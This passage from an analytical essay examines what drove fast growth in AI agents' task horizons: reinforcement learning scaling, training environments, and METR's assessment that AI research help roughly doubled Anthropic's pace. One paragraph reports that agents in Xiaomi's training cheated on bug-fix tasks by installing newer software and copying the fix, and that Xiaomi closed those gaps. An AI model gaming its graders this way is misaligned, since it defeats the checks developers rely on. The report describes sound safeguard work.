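|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The shapes of the spending curves are better evidence about causes. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped improving at a low cost, whereas GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of spending adding a roughly similar gain, so the older models would not have matched the newer ones by spending more. But computing for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so this is only partly a test of inference compute. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and that the measure leaves out people working with AI.

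Token budgets will matter more for the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's measurements in November 2026. If AISI's relationship between tokens and human time holds for tasks that long, a 40-hour task needs about 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A token limit that was high enough for the old suite could stop agents partway through the new tasks, especially the longest ones.

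## What reinforcement learning and other post-training added

Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones, and a likely reason is how companies train them. Since 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning to give models practice at reasoning and using tools. This practice is probably much of the reason time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025. Some analysts expected its effect to fade once reinforcement learning made up a large part of training costs. Horizons were still growing quickly in late 2026, though better pretraining may have replaced some of reinforcement learning's effect.

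### What a model learns from practice

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a typical procedure. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores each one. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the pass/fail scores.

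In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model has to deal with the results of its own commands, including its mistakes. Attempts in which it responds to a failed command by trying something else are more likely to pass, so training strengthens that behavior. This could explain why o1 seldom repeated failed actions in the runs that Kwa and colleagues examined.

Practice may also make models more persistent. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke recalls an Apple experiment with a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Models that could carry out any short part of the solution would not start when the whole thing took hundreds of moves. Goedecke's "pet theory" is that training on longer and longer agent runs made models less likely to give up. Earlier models had room to improve, since o1 gave up too early in half of its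 failures in Kwa and colleagues' sample.

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of longer reasoning, which increases the computation they can usefully spend on each task. Ord estimates that when companies first turned ordinary models into reasoning models, most of the gain came from longer reasoning, and less came from improvement at a fixed length. In one example, the reasoning model produced about 30 times as much reasoning as the ordinary model.

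Both effects probably contributed to Xiaomi's results. During reinforcement learning, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's success rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. Token use generally rose as well. If METR's formula with *β* = 1 applied to this benchmark, a single round of reinforcement learning would have roughly doubled both models' horizons (1.9 times for Pro and 2.0 times for Flash).

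### How much compute companies spend on it

Each step of Xiaomi's training used about 25,000 attempts averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning for the Pro model cost $2.6 million. Generating the attempts took 43.8% of this, updating the model took 43.5%, and grading took the remaining 12.7%.

Xiaomi gives no cost for pretraining, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The Pro model uses 42 billion parameters for each token, and Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's arithmetic capacity. With Epoch AI's chip speed and an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, pretraining would have cost $12–28 million. Reinforcement learning would then account for about 8–18% of the two costs combined.

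Other companies appear to have used a much larger share of compute for post-training. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own post-training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% was the compute used to train the original model, Cursor used almost six times as much as Moonshot. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that ratio.

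It isn't clear that spending a larger share of compute on reinforcement learning is better. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a fixed budget, the best share for reinforcement learning was low when the budget was small and rose as the budget grew. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises at first but later falls, and pretraining always gets the most compute. These results may not apply to the leading models, which work on tasks lasting hours.

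### Why reinforcement learning might scale poorly

Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Using about 100 times as much compute to answer raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold.

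The estimate depends on a few charts for one type of mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the first two charts. Epoch AI replied that the data on scaling are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

Even if the figure is right, it may be less discouraging for time horizons than it sounds. Under METR's formula with *β* = 1, raising success from 20% to 80% on tasks of a given length makes the horizon 16 times as long, which is four doublings. If success on METR's tasks responded to reinforcement learning as AIME scores did, those four doublings would take 10,000 times the compute, or a tenfold increase for each doubling. Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity implies one doubling for every 4.6-fold increase in training compute, so reinforcement learning would be less effective, but not hopelessly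 so.

Ord gives a possible reason for the poor scaling in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model predicts a token and then sees the correct one. Late in training, most tokens are fairly predictable, so each provides only about 3 bits of new information. A pass/fail score provides at most one bit, however long the attempt was. If the model passes with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

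−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of one bit of information when the model's chance of success, *p*, is 50%, and about 0.47 bits when it is 90%, because a more predictable result is less informative. The most a model can learn per token is therefore one bit divided by the number of tokens in the attempt.

| Type of training | Most information per token | Compared with pretraining |
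|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 3 bits | – |
| Attempts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times less |
| Attempts of 130,000 tokens, as in Xiaomi's training | 0.000008 bits | 390,000 times less |
| Attempts of 1 million tokens | 0.000001 bits | 3 million times less |

Ord uses a figure of 10,000 tokens for the first reasoning models and guesses that o3 needed about a million output tokens on METR tasks at its 50% horizon. At one bit per attempt, a full step of Xiaomi's training would provide 25,000 bits, or about 3 kilobytes, from about 3 billion tokens.

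These are upper limits, and some bits are more useful than others. A coding agent gains more from learning whether a program works than from learning the exact wording of a careless web comment. Graders can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit. Ord suspects that the loss of information makes models less broad, so they improve greatly at the tasks companies train them on but less at everything else.

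Reinforcement learning's compute disadvantage would slow progress over time only if it grew, which it should if companies train on longer and longer attempts. If reinforcement learning always needed 30,000 times as much compute to teach the same thing, each tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same gain as it would without the disadvantage.

### The forecast of a one-time boost

Cost is another reason to expect a slowdown. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a company can increase it tenfold and raise total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had increased reinforcement learning compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would be impossible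 in the foreseeable future.

The commentary on METR's January 2026 release used similar reasoning to predict slower growth. It suggested that the roughly tenfold yearly growth in 2024 and 2025 was a one-time boost from the cost of reinforcement learning catching up with that of pretraining. It predicted that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027. The two years of faster growth would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

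Post-training plausibly explains the faster growth in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. On METR's original suite, the horizon rose from about 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 137 minutes for GPT-5, almost four doublings in 15 months, compared with about two at the old rate. If SemiAnalysis is right, post-training and the longer reasoning it made possible account for nearly all of OpenAI's growth over that period.

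The predicted slowdown had not appeared by autumn 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released ten months later, had a horizon of roughly 40 hours, about a work week.

| Doubling time after November 2025 | Expected horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 hours |
| 3.5 months | 39 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's horizon is almost exactly on the faster trend. The comparison with Opus 4.5 is rough because METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon could also have been as long as 12 hours, but the implied doubling time would still be less than six months.

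This result is stronger evidence against the forecast's timing than against its explanation of the earlier growth, because other causes may have taken over as the boost from reinforcement learning weakened. For example, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, and SemiAnalysis says the company had fixed earlier problems with pretraining. The forecast also doesn't expect a full return to slower growth until 2027, so it could still prove partly right.

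### Patel's puzzle and what models learn from shorter tasks

In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* why progress had not slowed and might even have been speeding up. He gave two reasons to expect a slowdown. Longer tasks should yield less feedback for each computing operation, and companies could not quickly repeat the enormous increase in reinforcement learning that had produced o1 and o3.

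Reinforcement learning can help models complete longer tasks than the ones they practise on. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and must get every step right to pass. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% increases its success rate on 138-step tasks from 25% to 50%. It can learn this extra accuracy on ten-step tasks. It already passes 90% of those, so each result is less informative than a result on a 138-step task, but the attempts are so much shorter that they provide nearly eight times as much information per step.

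*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found such transfer in controlled experiments with Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle and web navigation. The researchers changed only the number of actions needed, keeping the rules and the reasoning the same. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make training unstable. Training became more stable when the agent could combine several actions into one or work towards intermediate goals, and agents trained this way did better on tasks longer than those they had practised on.

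*Reasoning Cache* reported a similar result for long reasoning, after training a model with 4 billion parameters to continue from summaries of its earlier reasoning. The token budget was 16,000 in training and 512,000 in testing. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 40% to 70%.

Skills learned on short tasks can also fail to transfer to longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on examples of four-step tasks until it completed them perfectly. It then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. Even when the researchers supplied a correct history before each step, the model chose the right action only 69% of the time in the eight-step tasks and 50% in the 16-step ones. The model was small and learned by imitation, so it may be a poor guide to reinforcement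 learning in large models.

Companies may also have lengthened their training attempts less than people expected. In 2025, Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* put the typical length at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and reported talk of 1 million to 100 million for the next generation. Xiaomi's average in October 2026 was only slightly above 100,000. Companies with longer-horizon models may train on much longer attempts, but at least one recent model improved a great deal without them.

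### An experiment with longer training attempts

Some skills may appear only in the later parts of long attempts. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, tested this by training four copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,000 recordings of a stronger model attempting tasks in a computer terminal. They cut the recordings off at a different length for each copy, after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, and gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in a version of Terminal-Bench. Because the models learned by imitation, the experiment tests what long examples teach but not how well reinforcement learning works on long tasks.

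| Training length (tokens) | Training time | Successful attempts | Successes after an error | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 hours | 78 | 61 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 22 hours | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 35 hours | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 51 hours | 110 | 83 | 26 |

Models learned to recover from errors when trained on longer recordings. In one task, the agent had to repair the build process for a Fortran program, and the first build always failed. The model trained on the longest recordings succeeded seven times out of eight, compared with three for the 8,000- and 12,000-token models and two for the 4,000-token model.

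But the model trained on 16,000 tokens also tended to keep working for too long. Its successful attempts averaged 12.7 turns, compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token model, and it had no more successes overall. On a simple task of collecting data from a website, it often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then broke the script or repeated the same correction. It succeeded five times out of eight, while the 8,000-token model succeeded every time. The evidence for over-persistence is weaker than the evidence for better recovery, because results on single tasks vary a lot. For instance, the 12,000-token model succeeded only three times on the website task.

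Dang and colleagues got better results by starting with short recorded attempts and adding longer ones later. A model trained on 8,000 tokens first and then on the longer recordings up to 16,000 had 123 successes instead of 110. Choosing the 75% of recordings whose later parts the model found most predictable raised this only to 126. Most of the improvement therefore came from training in two stages, although the extra rounds of training may also have helped. *KLong* (2026) uses a similar approach in reinforcement learning, lengthening the time limits as training proceeds, and reports large gains over other agents on very long tasks.

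### Better environments, training systems and base models

Training tasks have improved. A reinforcement learning environment combines a task, the software in which the agent works and a way to score the result. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, enough to buy a million of them at $1,000 each.

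Much of the work goes into making scores trustworthy. In Xiaomi's early experiments, agents asked to fix a bug sometimes installed a newer version of the software and copied the fix. Xiaomi had another agent search the environments for ways to cheat, and closed the gaps until that agent found no more. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training.

Better scoring can also provide more information than pass or fail. For many coding tasks, Xiaomi's grader compares all the attempts and ranks those that pass by quality. In a smaller test without this grader, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them reached the length limit, and success rates stopped improving. With the grader, success rates kept rising and length grew slowly.

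Gains from good environments can also carry over to unfamiliar software. Xiaomi trained a model in four simple scaffolds and tested it in three others, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Average success in those three rose from about 50% to 66%. All the tests used the same coding benchmark, so they don't show transfer to other kinds of work.

Cursor credits Composer 2.5's improvement over Composer 2 to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. Both versions started from the same Kimi K2.5 model, so a better starting model can't explain the improvement. Cursor's account doesn't show how much each change contributed.

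Companies have probably also learned to get more training from the same chips. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, so a company that moved from the bottom of this range to the top would get four times as much training from them. Goedecke argues that fixing bugs may matter more than clever ideas, citing a story that an early GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers at too low a precision. Outsiders don't know how much such fixes have contributed.

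Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more productive. If a model passes a long task once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a success, so nearly all the compute is wasted. If a better model passes 10% of the time, the chance rises to 81%. Rush found in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering a model's pretraining loss improved its performance after reinforcement learning. Progress in pretraining could therefore have lengthened horizons in 2026 partly by making reinforcement learning work better.

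Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) warns against treating any one of these advances as a reason to expect faster growth. A steady trend already depends on a series of improvements, each of which looks important to the people working on it. Redwood thinks that better environments drove a substantial part of the progress from late 2024 until the piece was written in 2025, and that growth would have slowed without such advances. It therefore expected better environments to keep progress close to the trend, not push it well above.

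This argument helps resolve Patel's puzzle, because new advances can offset the falling returns from older ones. It does not explain why growth has been faster than Redwood expected. In 2025, Redwood extrapolated that horizons would reach one month in about three years, which would require them to double roughly every six months starting from GPT-5. Horizons have since doubled about every three and a half months. Either the recent advances were unusually large, or companies have been making them more quickly.

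## Evidence from inside the laboratories

Companies may be advancing faster because AI systems now do part of the research. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview staff in 2026. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up by the time of the assessment. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though extra chips for experiments might have contributed. Outsiders can't check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

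### METR's estimate

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews. METR also received data from Anthropic, and a passage quoted by Mowshowitz lists figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although companies give it access and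 free tokens.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark questions is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's team was not unanimous in its overall judgement of "around twice", which also draws on unpublished evidence. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

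The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, part of the speed-up was catching up. This would fit nostalgebraist's observation that Anthropic's scores began accelerating more than a year after OpenAI's.

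The period also includes the release of Mythos Preview, which was probably much larger than earlier Claude models. Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Later unreleased models make that harder to believe because they also lie well above the old trend. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

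Treating these extra models as fully independent overstates the evidence they provide. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user points out that two of them have the same dates as public models and score within two points of those models, a difference equal to about three weeks of progress. Each pair may be two versions of the same pretrained model. The user also found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data well. Allowing for a jump therefore leaves some acceleration, but less than METR's main estimate.

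A faster rise in the index should also mean faster growth in time horizons, if their past relationship still holds. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon of Anthropic's models doubled about every 3.7 months. At twice that pace, it would have grown from 5.3 hours in November 2025 to roughly 300 hours by October 2026, or nearly two months of full-time work. METR's original tasks can't measure a horizon that long, so there is no good test of this prediction. At OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon fits the trend already in place in 2025.

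AI research labour also can't explain why horizons began to grow faster in 2024. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role even in late 2025.

### Explaining progress and explaining its acceleration

Training compute could explain much of the progress in AI but none of its acceleration. The "Earlier growth" column in the table below shows the even split between training compute and algorithms from Whitfill and colleagues' model. If capability then starts to improve twice as fast while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the additional growth, assuming capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

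| | Earlier growth | Faster growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Algorithms | 1.27 | 3.89 | 2.62 |
| Effective compute | 2.62 | 5.24 | 2.62 |
| Training compute's share | 52% | 26% | 0% |

*Growth figures are in log units a year.*

In this calculation, training compute contributes nothing to the acceleration but still provides about a quarter of the growth in the faster year. Over seven years, six at the old rate and one at the new, it provides 45% of the growth. The starting figures describe the industry up to 2025 and may not fit Anthropic, but the distinction between contributing to growth and contributing to acceleration applies to any company. METR's finding about the past year does not mean that Anthropic could have reached its current capabilities with training runs the size of those in 2023.

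With Anthropic's records of training compute, METR could check much better than outsiders whether compute had started to grow faster. McCandlish later said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with METR's conclusion, although this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

METR's estimate that AI contributed about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026 has a weaker basis. METR calls it subjective and substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

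Anthropic also removed key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they might show directly whether training had become more efficient. The public version doesn't divide the speed-up between stages of training, so readers can't tell whether pretraining or reinforcement learning improved faster. Publishing everything still might not settle the question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

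According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make them harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could help other companies move faster.

Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. Brinsa reports that in August 2026 the company publicly said AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. A confidential version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July. The agreement adds only a little support, since both estimates rely on Anthropic's data.

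### From more capable AI to more research labour

AI can speed up its own development. More capable models do more research, so a company can try more ideas. Some of those ideas become better algorithms, which produce more capable models. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop, goes through it one stage at a time.

Davidson updates most on the first stage, from capability to labour. A moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large rise in how much research work AI can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly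 significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, estimated the gain in researchers' productivity from how much code they produced. Anthropic had reported that each contributor added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so Kwa used the formula

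*U* = *M*^*β*

where *U* is the gain in a researcher's total output, *M* is the increase in code, and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* is one half, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive.

Kwa found that the result depends more on what the extra code is worth than on how easily code can replace other kinds of research work, which has little effect. AI may write longer code for the same job, and researchers may ask for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a rough figure Kwa takes from an earlier METR trial, the gain falls to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5, assuming that AI helps only with code, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

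Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In METR's earlier trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Part of the reason was their inexperience with AI tools, which is less likely at Anthropic.

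### From research labour to better algorithms

Even a large gain in labour speeds up algorithmic progress by much less, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, doubling the speed of research takes 3.5 times as much labour.

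Doubling the rate of capability growth takes even more, because part of that growth comes from training compute, which has not sped up. In the table above, algorithms have to improve 3.1 times as fast, while Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of Cotra's multiple, or four to nine times.

Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the gain in labour would have to be around tenfold. This is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but both numbers are too rough for the match to mean much.

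Kwa's estimate gives a different result. If researchers were 2.5 times as productive with unchanged compute, algorithms would improve about 1.7 times as fast. With the growth rates in the table, capability would then improve only 1.3 times as fast, at the bottom of the range METR considered likely. Either AI became much more useful to researchers between spring and October, or something else also contributed to the doubling.

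Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up came from new opportunities that made progress easier, such as reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. But such opportunities can explain only a small part of the speed-up if METR is right that AI labour caused most of it.

### More chips for experiments

Another possibility is that Anthropic used more compute for research. METR's confident conclusion is about training compute, and a company can run many more experiments without growing its final training runs any faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this probably happened. When AI lets researchers prepare more experiments, chips to run them become more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to provide more.

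One Anthropic researcher's account fits this argument. The researcher says people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more. Each additional experiment needs some compute, although small ones may need very little.

The table uses Greenblatt's formula to calculate how the credit changes under three ways of doubling the speed of research. The increase in compute is on top of its earlier growth, and the shares are on a logarithmic scale.

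| Increase in research compute | Increase in labour from AI | AI labour's share of the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 times | 100% |
| 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 71% |
| 2 times | 2 times | 55% |

If compute and labour grew equally, labour's share would be 44% (55% of METR's 80%), which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration. With the smaller increase in compute, labour's share would be 57%.

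Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives and has no direct evidence of how much research compute the company added. Anthropic could probably afford more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But buying chips takes time, and moving them from final training runs or customers leaves less compute for those uses, so research compute may not have kept up with the gain in labour.

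The credit can also be assigned in more than one reasonable way. If Anthropic provided the extra chips because AI had made researchers more productive, better AI caused part of the increase in compute. METR's 80% could then be right about what would have happened without AI, while Tadepalli's lower figure would be right about the direct contribution of AI labour. The lower figure is more relevant to a rule that limits research compute, because researchers would then have more ideas than they could test.

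Some economists expect compute to limit progress so strongly that extra labour would hardly help. Davidson argues that a doubling of progress rules this out, since labour growth accelerated and compute growth did not. But if research compute also grew faster, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour can do alone. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow progress later.

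*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That could be because labour needs few extra chips, or because Anthropic expects to have plenty of them. The redacted analysis of bottlenecks might show which explanation is right.

### How companies divide their compute

Records of how companies use their chips could help settle whether hardware or algorithms and training drive longer task horizons. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, so final training runs can be a poor guide to a company's total research effort. This is weak evidence about 2026, when AI agents were doing far more of the work and training runs had grown.

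In 2026, Anthropic proposed that AI companies report how they allocate compute, and published a snapshot of its own allocation. Testing Tadepalli's explanation would require several snapshots, from before and after October 2025, that separate experiments from final training runs. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

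AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. In the model behind *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli separates this inference compute from the compute for training and experiments. If AI systems learn to do more kinds of research but need as much compute to run as before, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. A fixed supply of chips can support ever faster progress only if the systems also come to need less compute for a given amount of work.

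Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields 1.07 doublings (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) in the research work a given amount of compute can do. Progress can keep accelerating without more chips only if this figure is above 1. The corresponding figure for the range of tasks AI can do is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations that allow for these uncertainties. The model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training, so the real chance of continued acceleration with a fixed number of chips could be lower.

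Continued algorithmic progress may also require training runs to keep growing. Davidson points out that much of this progress may depend on methods that help only, or mainly, at larger scales. AI researchers could then find improvements quickly while training runs are growing, but far fewer if the runs stop growing. METR's assessment can't test this, because Anthropic's training compute grew throughout the period.
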